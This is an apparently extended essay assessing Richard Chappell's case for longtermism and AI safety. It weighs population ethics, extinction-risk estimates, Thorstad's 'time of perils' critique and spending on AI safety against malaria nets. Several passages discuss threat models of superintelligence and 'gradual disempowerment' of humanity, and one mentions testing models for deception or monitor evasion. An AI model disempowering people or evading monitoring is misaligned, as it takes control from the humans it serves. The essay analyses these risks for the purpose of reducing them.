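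One of Chappell's commenters tried to make that easier to accept. Neutralists deny only that we should create people for their own sake. Living people often want children, and much of their work in science, art and politics would lose its meaning if civilisation were about to end. The party would have to make up for these losses. The commenter also thought that Cleopatra's choice horrifies us because we imagine losing lives we already have. Chappell answered that he was appealing instead to the fact that we're glad we came to exist. The commenter replied that a person can be glad of this without thinking it important to create others like her.

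This shows why neutralists would usually oppose extinction in practice. But it gives them no reason to oppose extinction if the last generation has stopped caring about the future and dies out contentedly. Many people will feel that something of great value is lost even then, and Chappell's view explains why.

But other views can also explain the preference for utopia over the rock. Long Now Boston quotes an alternative on which we should care about "the continuation of the human story" rather than the number of lives. On this view, we have unfinished business, including injustice to put right and creativity we haven't used. Someone who believes this can prefer utopia while denying that a trillion future people matter more than 10 billion. Chappell's contrast between life-affirming views and neutrality leaves out this possibility, so the rock example doesn't by itself show that we should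 multiply value by the number of lives.

The weight given to future lives makes a large difference to how bad extinction is. According to City Journal, Setiya finds it natural to think that a disaster killing 99% of people would be almost as bad as one killing everybody, while MacAskill thinks extinction would be much worse. If only the 8 billion people alive now count, extinction is about 1% worse, because it kills another 80 million. If it also prevents a trillion future lives, each given 1% of the weight of a present life, and the survivors of the smaller disaster would have rebuilt, extinction is more than twice as bad.

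Some critics reject Chappell's starting intuition. In a 2017 paper, he imagined that a colony of flourishing people will appear in a distant, inaccessible realm unless you eat a certain apple. He thinks you clearly have a reason not to eat it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell’s “Rethinking the Asymmetry”* suggests that such lives appeal to us mainly because we think of the good that people do for one another, and that isolated lives would appeal to us less. It adds that even the best real lives contain heartbreak, loss and death, whereas the colony's absence would cause no problem. These points won't persuade anyone who finds it obvious that a happy life is worth having. But the reply also argues that even if such lives are good, creating them may never justify leaving extreme suffering unrelieved, and Chappell could be right about the value of future lives without answering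 this objection.

### More people, and who has to have them

Tina Rulli criticises longtermism in *Effective Altruists Need Not Be Pronatalist Longtermists* (2024), published in the same special issue as Chappell's paper. She rejects MacAskill's argument that we should make sure the future has a great many people if it will contain more good than bad. She argues that his argument ignores moral considerations most people would accept. Her alternative, a "critical benefit theory", lets effective altruists concentrate on protecting actual future generations from serious harm without working hard to make them larger.

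Chappell can accept much of this, since he also gives extra lives less weight. But his impersonal reasons grow with the number of good lives, so he still has some reason to want a bigger population. Rulli shows how someone could care a great deal about the future without accepting that reason.

Anyone who focuses on actual future people faces the non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and when they conceive, so a reckless climate policy would lead to different people being born. If their lives are worth living, it's hard to say that the policy harmed them, because they wouldn't otherwise have existed. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Elliott Thornley uses this problem against theories on which an outcome can be worse only if it's worse for someone. He notes that if those theories are false, many of the remaining ones give us a strong extra reason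 to prevent extinction.

Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* (2026) puts the worry about numbers more crudely. It describes longtermism as the view that our main goal should be to have as many descendants as possible, provided this increases total well-being. Nothing Chappell defends implies this view. He doesn't make total well-being our main goal, and he denies that anyone has a duty to have children.

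In *The No Duty → No Good Fallacy*, Chappell responds to the common argument that creating happy lives can't be good, because then we'd all have to produce as many children as possible. He points out that nobody reasons this way about kidneys. You don't have to give one to a stranger, but saving a dialysis patient is still good. Pregnancy is arguably more demanding than donating a kidney, even without counting the work of raising the child, and this is enough to explain why there's no duty to have children.

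As a recent example of the fallacy, he cited "Visionaries and Crackpots, Maniacs and Saints: Existential Risk and the Politics of Longtermism", by the philosopher Alex McLaughlin. The paper claims that rejecting neutrality seems to bring "a moralism about procreative choice" that is in tension with basic feminist commitments. McLaughlin replied in the comments that this wasn't a claim about duties. To moralise, in this sense, is to judge a decision morally when that is out of place. Chappell apologised in case he had misread the passage, but he thought the weaker claim contained a similar mistake, since donating a kidney does good even though we shouldn't moralise about what people do with their kidneys.

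McLaughlin conceded that "basic" might be too strong, and explained that the concern was not mainly about blaming individuals. Moralised views about having children have helped to subordinate women, and longtermists want to shape society's priorities. Chappell agreed that people should see having children, like adopting, as a good thing to do, but that the choice should be entirely theirs.

Chappell is right about duties, and McLaughlin takes no position on whether neutrality is true. The remaining worry is a political one about the effects of teaching people that having children is morally good, and an analogy with kidneys can't settle it. This worry has little bearing on preventing extinction, because someone can work on pandemic preparedness without wanting people to have more children. It's more relevant to MacAskill's hope that "future civilization will be big".

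### From value to priority

Even if future lives have great value, influencing the long-term future might not be a key moral priority. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt distinguish weak longtermism, which says it is one of the key priorities, from strong longtermism, which says it is the most important one. They suggest that the usual case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individuals. Chappell defends only the weak version, but even that requires that we can do something now to improve the future enough to compete with other ways of helping.

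Spending $1 million on malaria nets saves about 200 people. If a trillion future lives count for 1% each, and we consider only those lives, the same million has to reduce the probability of extinction by one in 50 million to do as much good. If they count for half each, one in 2.5 billion is enough. No experiment could detect such small changes, so a donor has to rely on judgement about which projects work. The comparison also changes if she counts the benefits to people now alive. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that these benefits can justify much of the spending. It changes too if she shares the philosopher David Thorstad's doubts that the stakes are so astronomical.

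Chappell leaves all of this open. He says longtermists might work on particular risks, investigate what the risks are, or promote general progress so that later generations can cope better. He claims only that the long-term future is important in principle, which is a claim about value. A donor could accept this claim and still buy bed nets because she knows of nothing that would predictably make the far future better.

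Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, give her a reason for caution. They grant MacAskill's point that people sometimes benefit others as an end in itself and rarely harm them as an end in itself. But because it's easier to do harm than good, they expect the accidental effects of our actions to be harmful more often than beneficial. If they're right, she can't rule out that a project meant to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 50 million would increase it instead.

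## What follows for giving priority to AI risk?

Chappell says almost nothing about AI in the paper beyond listing it among EA's current causes, and he leaves open how to protect future generations. A reader could accept the whole paper, including the life-affirming view, and still have no reason to fund AI safety research ahead of malaria nets. Chappell does argue for taking AI seriously in his essays, but mostly against people who would ignore the problem.

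### Averaging over rival models

Chappell posted *X-Risk Agnosticism* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) on the EA Forum on 8 June 2023, a month after the first draft of the paper and five months before the preprint. He isn't sure how best to estimate the chance of a global catastrophe this century. One could reason from history, in which humanity has never wiped itself out, or take the apparent absence of alien civilisations as a sign that intelligent species rarely last. One could also trust the specialists, many of whom are very worried about AI, or judge the arguments directly. Since he can't tell which approach is best, he gives some weight to each.

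The resulting average can be alarming even if most of the models are reassuring. Someone who puts 90% of her credence in models where the risk is practically zero, and 10% in models where it's 10%, ends up with an estimate of about 1%. Chappell leans towards about 1% and considers anything from 0.1% to 5% reasonable, though he admits these are "basically made-up numbers". They cover every kind of existential risk, so his figure for AI alone is presumably lower.

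Chappell compares this with living near a nuclear power station. The chance of a disaster in your lifetime may be below one in a thousand, but you'd still want the station to have safety engineers. He thinks society should invest in reducing the risk of global catastrophe unless we can be confident that the risk is below something like one in a million. But he rejects spending 99.9% of the world's resources on the problem, because that would put far too much trust in one view, and he considers 0.001% too little. In a world economy of about $100 trillion, 0.001% would be $1 billion a year, so his position allows almost any budget above that.

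### The basic argument

In January 2026 Chappell made a more specific case in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, subtitled *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. It concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and has four premises:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, because nothing in principle prevents it and we shouldn't assume that politics will. We can't be confident that it's more than a decade away, and should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
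2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. Even if progress is gradual, humanity could lose power bit by bit, and this "gradual disempowerment" is a highly credible concern.
4. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. A 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that we can't be confident of surviving is enough to count.

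Chappell concludes that AI risk calls for urgent research and precautions. He doesn't say which precautions, since he is addressing only people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing.

The 1% in the last premise is the chance of building superintelligence, not of dying from it. If there is a 1% chance of building it and a 10% chance that it then kills everyone, the risk of extinction is 0.1%. With 8 billion people alive, that is still an expected 8 million deaths.

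One commenter put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in 10 million, or 800 expected deaths. At $5,000 a life, removing the risk completely would be worth $4 million. The commenter supported some research and precautions but didn't think more were urgent. An estimate that low needs a very good model to support it, but the commenter mentioned only that they knew of no quantitative empirical modelling that suggested a higher one.

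### Is superintelligence remote?

Another commenter, an AI researcher, thought the chance of superintelligence in any given decade was far below 1%. The researcher argued that today's language models can't work out which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently, that most of the ideas behind them are old, and that the past decade has added only one major innovation, the transformer architecture of 2017. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, and nobody built a general-purpose digital computer for another hundred years.

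Chappell replied that we shouldn't treat all decades alike. He argued that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that has already had startling progress, and in which a fair number of experts think further progress of the same kind could produce it. He thought it incredible to deny that the present would be among the 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. If each of those periods were equally likely to be the last before superintelligence, the present would have a 1% chance of being that period. In his view, Lovelace should have reasoned the same way, while remaining about 99% sure that progress would soon hit a hurdle.

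A third commenter started with a 25% chance of human-level AI within a century, or 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. Dividing that by five for the coming decade gives 0.5%, which the commenter still found worrying. The commenter admitted that 25% might be far too high.

AI progress in 2026 has favoured Chappell's side of this exchange. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. It's still reasonable to doubt that such systems will learn on the job as people do, but it's no longer reasonable to be more than 99% sure, as the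 researcher needed to be, that nothing like current technology leads to superintelligence.

### One century or two thousand

Even if the risk is real, surviving this century may not give humanity a long future, because something else could kill everyone in the next one. Thorstad has pressed this objection in several papers, and he discusses the mistake of ignoring this background risk in the podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*.

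Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth 1, and the risk of extinction in every century is *r*. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and adding up these chances for every *n* gives the future an expected value of (1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 20%, that's 4. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, raises it to 1/*r*, or 5. For any constant risk, the gain is one century's value, which is still enormous but not astronomical.

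The gain is much larger if we live in what longtermists call a "time of perils", a period of high risk that will be followed by very low risk if we get through it.

| Risk of extinction | Value of the future | Value without this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 20% now, 0.01% per century later | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1% in every century | 99 | 100 | 1 |
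| 1% now, 0.01% per century later | 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 |

Thorstad argued that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. Chappell replied in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that this isn't enough, because even a 1% credence in extremely high stakes can dominate the expected value. If you give 1% to the second row of the table and 99% to the first, the expected gain is about 21, with 20 coming from the second row and 0.99 from the first.

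But that figure depends on a present risk of 20%. With Chappell's guess of 1%, the same calculation uses the last two rows and gives 1 + 0.99, or about 2, so removing this century's risk is worth about two centuries instead of one. Chappell could get a far larger number by assuming that later risk falls even further, or that later centuries will contain many more people, but he'd have to defend those assumptions as well.

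He suggests two ways the future could become much safer. Humanity might spread so widely through space that no disaster could reach everyone, or safely aligned AI might protect us, for instance by using universal surveillance to find threats. He grants that both are speculative, and that the surveillance would need strong liberal protections to keep it from becoming a dystopia. The second route also requires solving the AI safety problem first.

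A commenter on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* worried that anyone who believes in a long future must give the 100th century an absurdly small risk of extinction, but later withdrew the objection after noticing that the risk could fall quite slowly. Suppose the risk in the Nth century is 1/N, which makes it just under 5% in the 21st. The expected length of the future is then infinite, because the chances of surviving through each century add up without limit, but the sum grows very slowly. If every century is worth the same, the next billion years are worth only about 260 centuries in expectation, and removing this century's risk adds about 13. A slow decline in risk therefore makes prevention more valuable than Thorstad's constant risk does, but still worth far less than 2,000 centuries.

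### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad responded on 26 December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He objects to giving an implausible claim a modest probability without new evidence, then using the enormous stakes to justify acting on it. Anybody can invent more claims of this kind. He imagines a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, which would be terrible but which we don't need to prepare for. He argues that most detailed stories about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because they can't all be true.

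Thorstad also notes that the largest estimates require existential risk to be startlingly high now, perhaps 10–20% this century, then to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries and stay low for something like a million or a billion years. He doesn't think it's obvious that the probability of all this is anywhere near 1%, or even near one in 100,000. At one in 100,000, the 2,000 centuries in the table add only 0.02 to the expected gain, which leaves it at about 1.

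Repeating the move makes the problem worse. Longtermists also use it when people doubt that tiny chances of huge benefits should guide our choices, or think other duties come first. If an argument needs three independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

In the comments, Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread his essay, which was about how to combine rival models and used the 1% only as an illustration. He's right about that, and "probably false" isn't enough to defeat an argument about expected value. Thorstad answered that his academic readers already know how uncertainty works, and that he'd rather let them choose their own probabilities. But neither of them settles how likely the time of perils is. Chappell pointed to the researcher Carl Shulman's case for lasting stability and said he had nothing distinctive to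 add.

The commenter David Mathers explained why the comparison with carols is unfair. People generally don't want humanity to die out and will probably keep trying to prevent it as long as people exist, whereas nobody is working towards endless carols. This makes a large fall in risk much more plausible than an arbitrary story about the future, but it gives less support to the idea that the risk will then stay low for a million years without exception. A 1% probability that the risk will both fall and stay low for that long could be right, but it needs an argument.

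### People alive now

Shulman and Thornley try to avoid this dispute by counting only people who are already alive. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves about 8 million of them in expectation. At $5,000 a life, that's worth $40 billion.

A government should be willing to pay much more. Suppose a country of 340 million people will spend $10 million to save one citizen. The same cut in risk saves 340,000 of its citizens in expectation, so it is worth $3.4 trillion to that country even if it ignores everyone else. The spending is harder to justify for a donor, who can save lives much more cheaply by buying malaria nets.

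The open question is whether money can buy the reduction. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. If the catastrophe would have killed everyone, a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. The same billion spent on nets would save 200,000. If only present lives count, AI safety spending does better than nets when its chance of success is above 1 in 40,000. Adding a trillion future lives at 1% of the weight of present ones raises the 80,000 to the equivalent of 180,000 present lives, still slightly fewer than nets would save.

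Greaves and MacAskill offer their figure as a lower bound, so AI safety may well be the better option. But the figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the choice between AI and malaria can depend on a factor of two or three.

The AI researcher who objected to Chappell's essay also denied that the problem was tractable, arguing that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. But researchers can test today's systems for deception or attempts to evade monitoring, and later systems may well develop from them. The researcher's other complaint, that most safety work has no measurable effect on the risk, is harder to answer. A new method might make today's models behave better without making superintelligence any safer. Chappell said he didn't know enough about the research to comment, but a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria needs to know whether the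 research reduces the risk.

The researcher thought AI risk wasn't neglected either, since companies, universities and some governments take it seriously and spend "massive funds" on safety. Neither side gave a figure. The field has certainly grown since Chappell wrote the paper, and the cheapest opportunities may be gone. But past spending is only a rough guide to how much good another dollar can do. If AI companies keep building more powerful systems, more safety work will be needed, and even a large budget could fall far short.

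One of Chappell's defenders in the discussion thought society should spend something on the risk of human-level AI within ten years, but wasn't sure how much EA money should go to it and personally donated to animal welfare. This position is consistent, because someone can accept Chappell's basic argument that society shouldn't ignore the risk and still believe her own money would do more good elsewhere.

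### What AI funding displaces

Some of EA's institutions have moved further towards AI. According to notices on the EA Forum, EA Funds is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and launching a Transformative AI Fund with a new full-time team. The new fund will focus on technical AI safety and AI governance, including how to govern a world that already has human-level AI. The old fund is closing because its managers decided to step back and believed that donors had trusted them in particular, so the closure isn't a judgement about other long-term risks. But donors who gave to the old fund out of general concern for the future will find that its successor focuses mainly on AI.

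Critics on the left often say that fears of an AI catastrophe distract people from the harm AI does now, such as discrimination and surveillance. Some critics also accuse effective altruists of bias about which parts of humanity are worth saving and which "could be sacrificed for the supposed good of the whole". Chappell responded to this in a forum comment about the writer Naomi Klein's low opinion of EA. He recalled a left-wing Princeton philosopher who called EA "ableist" because it doesn't guarantee funding for disability accommodations when other help would do more good. Chappell thinks it is the left that violates equal concern here, by favouring selected groups over the global poor.

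This doesn't answer the worry about distraction. Attention to future risks needn't reduce attention to present ones, since someone who fears gradual disempowerment has good reason to care about surveillance and corporate power today. But money given to one cause isn't available for another. Moving $1 million from malaria nets to AI safety means about 200 more deaths now, for a benefit that's much harder to estimate. So the global poor, whom Chappell invokes against the left, have a stronger complaint against AI funding than most of the people the left speaks for.

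### Can anyone foresee the long-run effects?

Persson and Savulescu feared that well-meant projects would often do accidental harm. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, defends a more radical doubt, based on the many possible consequences of our actions that we have never thought of. He argues that an altruist who wants to prefer one action for its overall effects needs grounds for expecting its consequences to be better overall, including the ones she's unaware of, and that it isn't enough for the action to seem sensible. On 19 June 2026, the day he posted his summary, Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, opened a competition for critiques of his work, with $7,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 more for a truly exceptional entry.

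One of DiGiovanni's examples is a pause in AI development. Responding to *Reasons to Act on Your Best Guess*, a reply to his argument, he said the example was meant to show that any definite answer seems arbitrary. A pause might give safety researchers more time, but it might also let less careful developers take the lead. If the overall effect could reasonably be anywhere from very bad to very good, a small extra benefit won't settle whether the pause is worth having. Nobody could estimate the political campaign's chances either, but with a pause, even the direction of the effect is in doubt.

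Chappell thinks this treats hard questions as if they were impossible to answer. In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, he advises people to "use your best judgment, don't suspend it!" In comments on the forum, he says we can reasonably expect that inventing the paperclip increased the number of paperclips that will ever exist. He suspects that any principle strict enough to stop us from believing that nuclear war is bad for the future would also rule out almost every contestable belief, including all of philosophy. A critic asked why he should trust himself more than an "Anti-Richard" who made the opposite judgements. Chappell replied that a sceptic could ask the same about trusting induction, and that at some point you have to look at the claims and judge which are more credible.

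He also borrows an argument from the philosopher Caspar Hare. In Hare's example, you can't rank a mountain holiday against a beach holiday, and adding $20 to either wouldn't change this. Someone puts a ticket for each holiday in a separate bag, without telling you which is where, and adds $20 to the bag on the right. You should obviously take that bag, even though you know you'd stop preferring it if you looked inside. So it can be rational to prefer an option even if a better-informed version of you would have no preference.

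Hare's argument works because you have no more reason to expect either ticket in one bag than in the other, so only the $20 distinguishes the bags. An AI pause differs because there are particular reasons to expect it to help and others to expect it to do harm, and nothing guarantees that they cancel out. Nuclear war is a much easier case. Chappell's reply therefore gives good support to the belief that we should avoid catastrophes, but much less to any particular AI policy for avoiding them.
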